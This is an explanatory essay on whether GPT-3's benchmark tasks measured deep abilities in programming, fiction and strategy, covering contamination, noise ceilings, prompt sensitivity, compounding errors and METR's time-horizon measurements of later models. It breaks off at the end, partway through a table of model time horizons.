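# Do the tasks GPT-3 was tested on measure the full depth of human ability in programming, novel writing and strategic reasoning?

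## What was GPT-3 tested on, and what would a deeper test require?

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It did well on dozens of short language tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. People disagreed about what this implied for work that takes a skilled person days or years, such as writing a large program, finishing a novel or outplanning a strong opponent. The question is whether the tasks in GPT-3's tests measure the full depth of human ability in programming, novel writing and strategic reasoning. If they don't, what would a better measurement look like, and how do later systems do on it?

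### The model and its prompts

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. GPT-3 reads and writes in tokens, units that average about 0.7 of an English word, and its training covered 300 billion of them. Most came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other web pages, two collections of books and Wikipedia. Training had a single objective, which was to assign a high probability to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. To produce text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats.

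A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, about five pages of a paperback. Anything further back had no influence on the text it produced next.

In 2020 researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3 unchanged and put the task into its input, the prompt. One of their word puzzles, in which stray characters separate the letters of a word, shows the method:

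```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The model continues the text, as it always does, and its answer is right if the continuation is "reciprocal". This prompt is called one-shot because it contains one solved example. Without that example it would be zero-shot, with only an instruction. A few-shot prompt contains as many solved examples as fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100. On this puzzle GPT-3 got 8% of the words right zero-shot, 45% one-shot and 67% with a hundred examples.

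Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from such examples or only recognises one from its training. They suspect that the answer varies by task. Artificial puzzles like the one above look like learning on the spot, whereas the ability to translate must come from training. They also say that one-shot or even zero-shot prompts seem the fairest way to compare the model with people, who rarely need dozens of examples, though the few-shot scores are higher and are the ones most often quoted.

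### The tasks and the scores

The tests covered more than two dozen datasets, most of them existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models). In some, GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage or the right ending to a story. In others, it had to answer trivia questions from memory or translate sentences between English and French, German or Romanian. It was also tested on pronoun puzzles, school science questions and reading comprehension exercises. SuperGLUE averaged its scores across eight tests of language understanding. Brown and colleagues also created their own tasks, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and writing short news articles.

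The table shows one paraphrased item from each of seven tasks, with the few-shot scores that Brown and colleagues report. COPA and WiC are part of SuperGLUE.

| Task | Sample item | Answer needed | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Two people with a torch notice a step cut in the rock, then see that there is more than one | One word ("step") | 86.4% | 68.0%, best earlier system |
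| TriviaQA | Which artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*? | A name | 71.2% | 68.0%, a fine-tuned system that could search documents |
| COPA (cause and effect) | Did my body cast a shadow because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut? | One of two options | 92.0% | 94.8%, best fine-tuned system |
| WiC (word meaning) | Does "outfitter" have the same sense in these two sentences? | Yes or no | 49.4% | 50% by guessing; 76.1%, best fine-tuned system |
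| ANLI, third round (inference) | A speaker complains that Congress has just widened a loophole. Is the loophole now gone? | True, false or neither | 40.2% | About 33% by guessing; 48.3%, best earlier system |
| Three-digit addition | 556 plus 497 | One number | 80.4% | Under 10%, the next-largest GPT-3 model |
| Two-digit multiplication | 95 times 45 | One number | 29.2% | Under 10%, the next-largest GPT-3 model |

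GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE as a whole, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT-Large (69.0), an older and far smaller model, and well below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). Its results were similarly uneven in most of the other groups of tasks. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it came within three points of the human baseline, which is the score of a specific group of people on the same test. On English exam questions for Chinese high-school pupils, it scored 46.8%, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. It translated well into English but poorly into Romanian.

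GPT-3 did little better than guessing on WiC and ANLI, which both require comparing two pieces of text. It scored 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds of ANLI. Brown and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that GPT-3 processes text in one direction only. This may hurt it on tasks that involve looking back over a passage and then giving a very short answer. A low score could therefore reflect the network's design or the form of the question as much as a general lack of understanding.

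Nearly every test item called for a word, a name, a number or a choice among options. On the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option and took the most likely one as its answer, so the model wrote nothing. Translation required about a sentence. The longest texts in any scored test were news articles of about 200 words and, in a follow-up, about 500, which readers could barely tell from human-written ones. An appendix includes four unscored poems in the style of Wallace Stevens. No task required a computer program, a chapter of fiction or a move against an opponent.

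Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, could also have inflated the scores. Brown and colleagues tried to filter out such overlaps before training, but a bug let some through, and a second training run would have cost too much. They therefore scored GPT-3 again on only those items that shared no long run of words with its training text. Most scores hardly changed. Those on a pronoun test and a test of everyday physics looked slightly inflated and are marked with an asterisk in the results. For three-digit addition, the researchers searched the training data for the problems themselves and found 17 of 2,000. The wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a one, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. On the whole, the scores accurately measure how well GPT-3 did the tasks in the tests.

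Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3's longer samples sometimes repeated themselves, contradicted themselves or included sentences that did not follow, and that they would "start to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages". This is the paper's most relevant finding for novels and large programs, but it is not quantified. Brown and colleagues based it on reading the model's output, and they released 500 unselected samples so that others could do the same. They also doubted that prediction alone would be enough, because the training objective gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and because useful systems might need to pursue goals.

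### Four properties of deep tasks

A task is deeper, as the term is used here, the more it requires long chains of dependent steps, consistency over a long span, judgement where the goal is open-ended, and skill near the top of the human range.

Building a compiler differs from completing one function in the number of dependent steps. A function that checks whether the brackets in a line of text match takes a programmer a few minutes and perhaps a dozen lines. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions a processor can run, has to split the code into symbols, work out its grammatical structure, determine the type of every value and lay out memory. Each stage relies on the one before it, and a small mistake in the memory layout may show up only much later, as a crash in an unrelated part of the compiled program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes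 a project from February 2026 in which 16 copies of an Anthropic model wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 working sessions and $20,000 in computing fees. According to InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), the copies worked in parallel on one shared body of code, so each also had to fit its changes to those of the others.

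Of GPT-3's tests, only the arithmetic ones varied the number of steps. Few-shot accuracy on addition was 100% with two digits, 80% with three, 26% with four and 9% with five. Some of that drop may come from how the model's input splits numbers into tokens. These results are still the closest the paper comes to measuring depth, and accuracy fell quickly across sums that a patient child could do on paper.

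A novel must also stay consistent over its whole length, and it can fail at this even if every sentence is good. StoryCloze, one of the benchmarks, tests a much shorter span. It gives the model the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and GPT-3 chose the correct ending 87.7% of the time. A novel of 100,000 words is about seventy times as long as the text GPT-3's context window could hold. If a character's brother dies on page 10, the character cannot take a phone call from him on page 250, but a model that no longer has page 10 in its context window cannot take the death into account unless something carries the fact forward.

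Tasks also differ in how far people agree on what counts as success. Almost everyone would accept the same correction of "The patient was died", but there is no such agreed answer to how to organise a large program so that other people can maintain it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review of Carlini's compiler by Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages. The first point in the summary is that "good software depends on judgment, communication, and clear abstraction". A stored answer key can't score those qualities. Even the grammar task involved a little judgment, though. Asked to improve a sentence in which Mary arranged for John "to rent a house cheap", GPT-3 fixed the word order and dropped "cheap", which changed the meaning. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in a caption that people disagree about what makes English good.

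Finally, it matters which people GPT-3 is compared with. On 374 analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2%, while the average applicant scored 57%. The average is a sensible comparison for a skill that most applicants have to some degree. It is a poor comparison for strategy games, where beating a typical player is very different from beating a champion, and it is no use for compilers and novels, because the average person has never written either. In these areas, it would be better to compare GPT-3 with people who do the work well.

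A task can be deep in one of these respects and shallow in another. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers takes many dependent steps but no judgement. A sonnet is short, but its goal is open and the best human examples are very good. A model may therefore improve in one respect without improving in the others. Large programs, novels and strategy contests are hard tests because each makes several of these demands at once.

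### Lacking an ability and failing to test for it

There is good evidence that GPT-3 lacked deep abilities. There is also good evidence, of a different kind, that its tests could not have shown whether it had them. These two claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

The claim about GPT-3's limited ability rests on evidence about the model itself, not on its benchmark averages. Its longer texts lost coherence, its context window held five pages, and its accuracy at arithmetic fell sharply as the numbers got longer. Later estimates of how long a task it could complete point to the same limits. The claim covers only GPT-3, a system from 2020, so it would remain true even if a later system did better.

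The benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper don't measure whether a model can keep a plot consistent for three hundred pages. Two models could have identical scores on every benchmark even if only one of them could do this. Because this limitation comes from the test items, it would apply even if GPT-3 had been brilliant at long work, and it applies to any later model that takes the same tests, however high it scores.

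In 2020, nobody could check whether a language model's results on short tasks predicted its ability at long ones, because no model could do the long work at all. Short tasks may still be informative about long ones, as a blood test is informative about the liver, but doctors trust the blood test because they have also examined the livers of many patients who took it. Even predicting benchmark scores from a model's skill at predicting text needed care. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that the benchmarks are different tasks from the one GPT-3 was trained on, so nobody could read future scores directly off the known trends in prediction. Inferring from benchmark scores whether a model could finish a novel is a further step, with less data to support it.

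Sceptics could not rely on the tests either. In *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen urged readers to look at GPT-3's samples because benchmark graphs gave a poor sense of the range of things it could do. If the tests missed even simple abilities that anyone with access could find by trying a few prompts, then a mediocre score on ANLI was weak evidence about what such models would never manage. Testing whether a language model could write a large program would require asking it to write one and finding a way to judge the result.

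## What does a human-level score on a short test show?

On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 came within three points of the human baseline. This means that its answers agreed with the stored answers almost as often as one group of people's answers did. It doesn't follow that GPT-3 understands a conversation almost as well as people do. The score is too high as a measure of understanding if the stored answers are too rough to distinguish careful reading from good guessing, or if the questions were in the model's training data. It is too low if the prompt failed to bring out a skill the model had.

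### The noise ceiling

A natural language processing researcher described the problem with stored answers in comments under Finnveden's post, and argued that matching human performance on a benchmark is a much weaker achievement than being equivalent to a human at the task.

Many benchmarks get their answers from annotators, who label sentences out of context. Suppose annotators must decide whether "Anna resigned" follows from "Anna left the firm in March". One says yes, because that is what people usually mean. Another says the question is open, because the firm may have dismissed her. Both readings are sensible. A lawyer handling Anna's case would know which one mattered, but annotators don't have that context, so they disagree, and the benchmark stores only one answer.

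Suppose that 80 of a test's 100 questions are clear and that people split evenly on the other 20. A careful person gets the 80 right and agrees with the stored answer on about half of the rest, for a score of about 90. A model that gets the clear questions right and guesses on the others also scores about 90, and so does a model that can explain exactly why each of the 20 is ambiguous and which further facts would settle it. The test cannot distinguish between these two models, and any model that scores well above 90 has either been lucky or learned the annotators' habits. Ninety is this test's noise ceiling, the score above which a benchmark cannot distinguish between models because its labels are ambiguous or wrong.

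The researcher thought that fine-tuned models had probably reached the noise ceiling on two large inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. But a few minutes with a model that scored well on MultiNLI were enough to find it inconsistent on examples that looked easy. Ambiguous labels make scores hard to compare only near the ceiling. On Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, people score 94.0% and GPT-3 scored 77.7%, and ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

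Finnveden accepted that equivalence was the harder standard but doubted that this mattered much in practice. He argued that people and machines differ so much in design that each will be better at some things, so by the time machines match people at everything, they will be far ahead at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, though people could still improve on a computer's play in some positions. Anyone who had waited for computers to be better in every position would have dated their victory at least 20 years late. The analogy helps explain when machines become useful, but it is less helpful for labelled benchmarks. The result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a program can clearly show that it is far better than the world champion. A model can't show on an ambiguous test that it reads better than the annotators, because its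 score depends on their opinions.

The two also disagreed about how hard the benchmarks were. Finnveden guessed that a score of 90% on most of them corresponded to at least 99% in ordinary use, because their builders pick difficult and ambiguous cases. The researcher replied that builders mainly pick tasks that are convenient, hard enough to leave room for improvement and easy enough for a new method to make visible progress. For SuperGLUE, the tasks also had to fit a simple format, with the model sorting sentences or pairs of sentences into a few classes.

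One remedy is to search for questions that people agree on and the model gets wrong. Annotators built ANLI this way against earlier models, and GPT-3's scores on it were close to guessing. The researcher pointed out that a true adversarial test would be harder still, because nobody had searched for questions that GPT-3 in particular would miss.

### Contamination

Contamination lets a model answer from memory, and its effect is hard to measure. Brown and colleagues checked for it by rescoring GPT-3 on the items that looked clean. For most benchmarks, they flagged an item if it shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training text, depending on how long the items were. This flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks.

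Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading comprehension datasets, more than 90% of the items matched, but in every match the researchers checked, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions about it. The training data did contain 132 puzzles, in a different format, from a pronoun test that preceded Winogrande, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the puzzles that weren't flagged. The test of everyday physics is harder to judge. GPT-3's score fell by three points without the flagged questions, but the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount, so the flagged questions may have been easier.

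If the clean items on a benchmark happen to be easier, they could also hide a real effect of memory. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because so many of the differences in score were close to zero, in small models as well as large ones.

Even without copying, scores on a benchmark can gradually improve faster than the skill it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters* that this happens when many researchers work to raise the score on one benchmark and keep the techniques that suit it. A search for matching words cannot detect this, but testing models on new questions may. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, than on the originals.

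### The news-article test

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell the model's news articles from human ones. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from newser.com, gave GPT-3 three earlier news articles as examples, and had it write about 200 words for each title. Around 80 Americans from the general public then read a mix of these texts and the real articles, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the machine-written texts came from a deliberately bad model, people were right 86% of the time. With 12 articles of about 500 words, the figures were 52% and 88%.

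This is good evidence that GPT-3's short articles looked real to ordinary readers, but the test did not measure whether they were true. The GPT-3 article that readers found hardest to identify as machine-written, with only 12% of judgements correct, reports that the United Methodist Church has agreed to split. It wrongly adds that the church split once before, in 1968, when about a tenth of the members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodist Church that year to create the United Methodist Church. A reader with no reason to check would not notice the error. Brown and colleagues point out that the model had no access to the facts behind a title.

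The researcher who commented under Finnveden's post made a similar point about the job of reporting. A reporter decides what is newsworthy, finds sources, works out which to trust and on what, agrees with them on how to use what they say, and takes responsibility for the result. GPT-3 did none of this, so the 52% greatly overstates its ability if taken as a measure of journalism.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021), a pseudonymous blogger who works with language models, suspected that GPT-3 also sometimes broke down in ways the average did not show. One GPT-3 sample in the post starts as a near copy of a Wikipedia article on a Harry Potter film, drifts into an invented plot in which the headmaster dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and ends as a film review. On this view, a figure like 52% means that most samples pass as routine news and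 a few are absurd. The results for single articles do not fit this view well, because readers judged even the most easily spotted GPT-3 article correctly only 61% of the time, and they should have spotted an absurd one far more often. Such breakdowns probably matter more in long or free-form texts than in 200-word news articles written with three examples to imitate.

### Why a prompt can understate ability

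For much of the post, nostalgebraist argues in the opposite direction, that prompting makes a model look less capable than it is. The argument starts with how people test what animals can do. A mouse that can find its way through a maze will do so if there is food at the end, but a language model has no comparable reason to answer a question correctly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to guess how a text continues, and some of its training text was written by people who were ignorant, confused or joking. If a prompt looks like a weak student's homework, the most likely continuation may be another mistake, and a model that predicts text better will be better at producing that mistake.

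The alternative, which nostalgebraist calls ecological evaluation, is to give the model a direct training signal for success. Researchers can fine-tune it on the task or build it into a program that learns by reinforcement, trying things and shifting towards whatever earns a reward.

Without such a signal, a score depends on both *a*, the share of questions on which the model attempts the intended task, and *c*, the share of those attempts it gets right. If it gets nothing right otherwise, its score is *a* × *c*. Suppose a small model has *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6, so it scores 30%, and a larger one has *a* = 0.9 and the same *c*, so it scores 54%. With a perfectly clear prompt, both could score 60%. The larger model scores higher only because it recognises the task more often, though the difference looks like a gain in skill. Prompted scores can therefore understate a model's ability and overstate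 how much that ability improved with size.

GPT-3's score on a test can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. On WiC, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 scored no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues tried a number of phrasings without finding one that worked. One user later closed half of the gap between GPT-3 and the fine-tuned models by rewriting the prompt, without any fine-tuning.

### What the examples in a prompt do

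If a score depends on the model recognising the task, solved examples might raise it just by making the task clear. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested this on French-to-English translation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Using two of the smaller GPT-3 models, they compared the GPT-3 paper's prompt format with formats of their own. One of theirs put "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it. Another said that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase. The table gives BLEU scores for the larger model, which had about 13 billion parameters. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

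| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | – | – |

With the plain labels, ten examples added almost nothing to the score. A single example lowered it, because the model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story to continue. Nobody can learn French from ten sentences, so the model must already have been able to translate, and the examples in the original format mostly served to identify the task as translation.

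Reynolds and McDonell had the resources to test only one task, and on the smaller model the plain labels without examples did slightly worse than the original format with ten examples. They also could not rerun the longest prompts, which had 64 examples. With those prompts, Brown and colleagues had reported a score of 38.3 for a model of this size, higher than any score in the table.

A blog post by another pseudonymous writer, janus, extends this work. As nostalgebraist recounts, janus looked at the failures on prompts without examples and found that the model had often produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of translating. Such outputs score close to zero, so a model can have a low average even if it translates well whenever it translates at all. An experiment by janus seemed to confirm that this was happening. Later research on GPT-3 supports this explanation. In *Dissecting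 In-Context Learning of Translations in GPT-3* (2023), researchers corrupted the example translations in the prompt. Corrupting the source sentences had surprisingly little effect, but corrupting the target sentences could ruin the result, so the examples worked mainly by showing what kind of text to produce.

The same doubt applies to arithmetic. nostalgebraist (2020) remarked in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that the prompts contained 50 solved problems, but nobody who can add needs 50 examples of addition, and it is hard to see what the fiftieth could teach that the first 49 had not. Even so, GPT-3's accuracy on four-digit addition rose from 4% with no examples to 14% with one and 26% with all 50. If the examples only made the task clearer, the 4% was a severe underestimate of what the model could do. Clarification is a less convincing explanation for the gains on the unscrambling puzzles,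 which GPT-3 had probably not seen in training.

### GPT-3 and a model 500 times smaller

Few-shot GPT-3 had a slightly higher average score on SuperGLUE than a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller, and nostalgebraist judged the two about level on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper. BERT-Large had the advantage of being fine-tuned on about 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, while GPT-3 saw 32 per task, though for some tasks BERT-Large had only a few hundred.

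The few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper may have hidden much of the model's ability. If they instead measured it accurately, a network 500 times the size of BERT had gained hardly anything from its size. In July 2021 nostalgebraist wrote that no one knew which was true and that no amount of prompting could settle it.

A note from that November retracts the statement that "no one knows". In March 2021 a paper had described P-tuning, a method that trains the prompt instead of having a person write it. With P-tuning, GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, but that didn't show how the full-sized GPT-3 would do. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources, compares GPT-3's scores with few-shot prompts to its scores after fine-tuning. On RTE, an inference test with two options, GPT-3 scored 69.0% with few-shot prompts and 85.4%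 after fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, which has three options, it went from 40.6%, not far above guessing, to 89.5%. BERT-Large scored 71.7% on RTE, so GPT-3, the larger model, was well ahead when both were trained on the task.

On balance, the evidence suggests that few-shot scores understated GPT-3's ability, at least on tasks as short as these. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-3 the skill rather than revealed it, since MultiNLI has 392,000 training examples, enough to teach a model a lot, including the annotators' habits. But nostalgebraist points out that researchers can get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, a small group of parameters that in effect strengthen or weaken existing patterns. That is easier to explain if the patterns were already in the model.

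### Samples instead of scores

Branwen proposed measuring the quality of GPT-3's samples by counting how many a reader has to go through to find one worth showing. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Branwen writes that it is hard to know what a 5% gain on a reading comprehension benchmark means for writing fiction. With the largest GPT-2 model, Branwen read 50 to 100 poems for each one selected. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, it took about five, perhaps only three. None of the scored tasks in the GPT-3 paper could have measured that improvement. The count is biased too, though, because Branwen, a GPT-3 enthusiast, wrote the prompts, set the standard and chose the poems.

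In August 2020 two critics, Gary Marcus of the company Robust AI and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, collected failures by GPT-3. Their paper, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, lists 157 short everyday scenes with GPT-3's continuations. OpenAI had refused them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them.

In one scene, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 added that the coffee was too hot and the pen started to melt, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another, someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When a dining table had to fit through a narrow doorway, GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half.

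Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these numbers are "essentially meaningless". They had designed the scenes to be difficult and tried them out on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw away the scenes that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many there were. Some of the remaining scenes are near duplicates. Because Marcus and Davis selected for difficulty, the 45% success rate understates how often GPT-3 would succeed on ordinary scenes, by an unknown amount.

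Defenders of GPT-3 could draw another reply from nostalgebraist's account of prediction. A scene that mentions an absent-minded slip, a blocked nose and a drink reads like the opening of a story about poisoning, where the drinker usually comes to harm. GPT-3's continuation may be a reasonable guess about how such a story goes on, even though it is wrong about grape juice.

The results also depended heavily on the setting that controls randomness. Summers-Stay ran most scenes twice, once so that GPT-3 always gave its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. Of the first 22 scenes that he ran both ways, 14 received a different mark the second time. In one scene, a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3's continuation placed the birth in Barcelona without randomness and in Tokyo with it. One failure is therefore weak evidence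 that GPT-3 could not handle a scene.

A success is also weak evidence of skill. After reading tens of thousands of samples from language models, nostalgebraist had seen them get the same fact right, then wrong, then right again, and no longer thought of them as having a stable set of skills.

The same test score can mean different things for a person and a language model. If a pupil gets half the questions on a mathematics test right, the teacher can usually assume that the pupil has learned some methods and not others, or got tired towards the end. A language model with the same score may fail at random. It may manage "find X" and fail at "solve for X", or make a mistake and then repeat it, because a text that contains one mistake is likely to contain more. Teachers can draw conclusions beyond the test from a pupil's score because they know how people fail. They need separate evidence to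 draw the same conclusions about a language model.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

The general problem is one of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. They developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The problem persisted after GPT-3. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

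To find out how well benchmarks support such claims, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third included a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Four in five relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, and 17% used another language model as a judge, which can have its own biases.

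These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, nearly every paper had at least one weakness, so the limits of GPT-3's tests were normal for the field and not a lapse by OpenAI.

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them and gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not be counted as failures of reasoning. In their review, Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about treating a score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

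For large programs and novels, the most important weakness is the choice of tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues' example of such a task is writing a correct database query from a plain-English request, which often takes a few minutes for someone who does it every day.

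## Why are long tasks harder than short ones?

Someone writing a short database query makes a handful of decisions, while someone writing a large program makes thousands, and a mistake in many of them would spoil the result. A small chance of error at each step therefore does far more damage in a long task than in a short one.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps and a language model gets each one right with probability *p*, that success at one step has no effect on the others, and that nothing can repair a mistake. The model completes the task only if it gets every step right, so its chance of success is *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 shows that the model succeeds half the time when the number of steps is ln 0.5 divided by ln *p*.

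| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. On a test of one-step questions, the same improvement would raise a score of 99.0% to 99.9%, or about one more right answer in a hundred. If the test's noise ceiling is 90%, the improvement doesn't show. Two models with nearly the same score on a short test can therefore differ tenfold in the length of the tasks they can do.

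In a reply to nostalgebraist's 2021 post, janus gave the example of a task about 100 tokens long that a single unacceptable token would ruin. A model that chose acceptable tokens 90% of the time would almost never finish the task, while one that did so 99.9% of the time would usually succeed. Accuracy on single steps could therefore improve gradually while the ability to do the whole task appeared quite suddenly.

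In response, nostalgebraist argued that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet generated text had improved smoothly as models grew. One reason for the smooth improvement is that a badly chosen word is often only odd, though enough odd words can make the whole text fail. Another is that even small models almost always choose acceptable words in ordinary prose. Sudden gains should appear only while a model's accuracy on the steps of a task is climbing from around 90% to 99.9%. Some kinds of step are harder than others, so models should reach that range at different times for different tasks.

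### Where the formula fails

GPT-3's addition scores fell faster than the formula predicts. It got 80% of three-digit sums right, which would mean about 93% accuracy per digit if each digit were one independent step. At that rate it would have got 75% of four-digit sums and 70% of five-digit sums right. The actual scores were 26% and 9%, so each step was harder in a longer sum, whatever the reason.

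In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested how long language models could repeat an easy operation without making mistakes. They gave the models a list that paired words with numbers, then told them each turn which words to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors afterwards. This happened with larger models too.

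Having models write out their reasoning before answering largely removed this effect. It also let them complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 additions, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

A model can complete longer tasks if it fixes its mistakes. One that makes an error in 1% of its steps, but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, does as well as one that errs in 0.1% of its steps. In the simple formula, this raises the length of task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts are no better. Programming suits this kind of repair because a crash or a failed test shows that something is wrong. GPT-3, however, could not go back and change what it had written.

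Later models became better at recovering from mistakes. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran language models as agents, which use tools step by step and see the results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1 by the reason they failed. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that did not work, and o1 only twice. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 could do more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

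Some tasks also contain a step that is much harder than the rest. Suppose a proof needs 100 routine steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one original idea that the model finds 5% of the time. The model would complete the proof about 4.5% of the time. Perfect accuracy on the routine steps would raise that only to 5%, because the proof is hard mainly due to the idea, not its length.

### How METR measures a time horizon

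Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a computer could score. The shortest, such as picking which of four file names is a shell script, take a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests stock-trading strategies by a factor of 30.

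METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to attempt most of the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. AI agents attempted each task about eight times.

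For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here *t* is the length of the task. Fitting the curve to the agent's successes and failures gives *h* and *b*. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *b* is 1.

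The result refers to human labour, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations, but people often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. An agent usually takes much less time than a person on the tasks it completes. Combining short tasks does not make a long one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This is close to the idea of depth as a chain of dependent steps.

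### From 9 seconds to 27 hours

METR's measurements start with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The figures below come from successive versions of METR's task set, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
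| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
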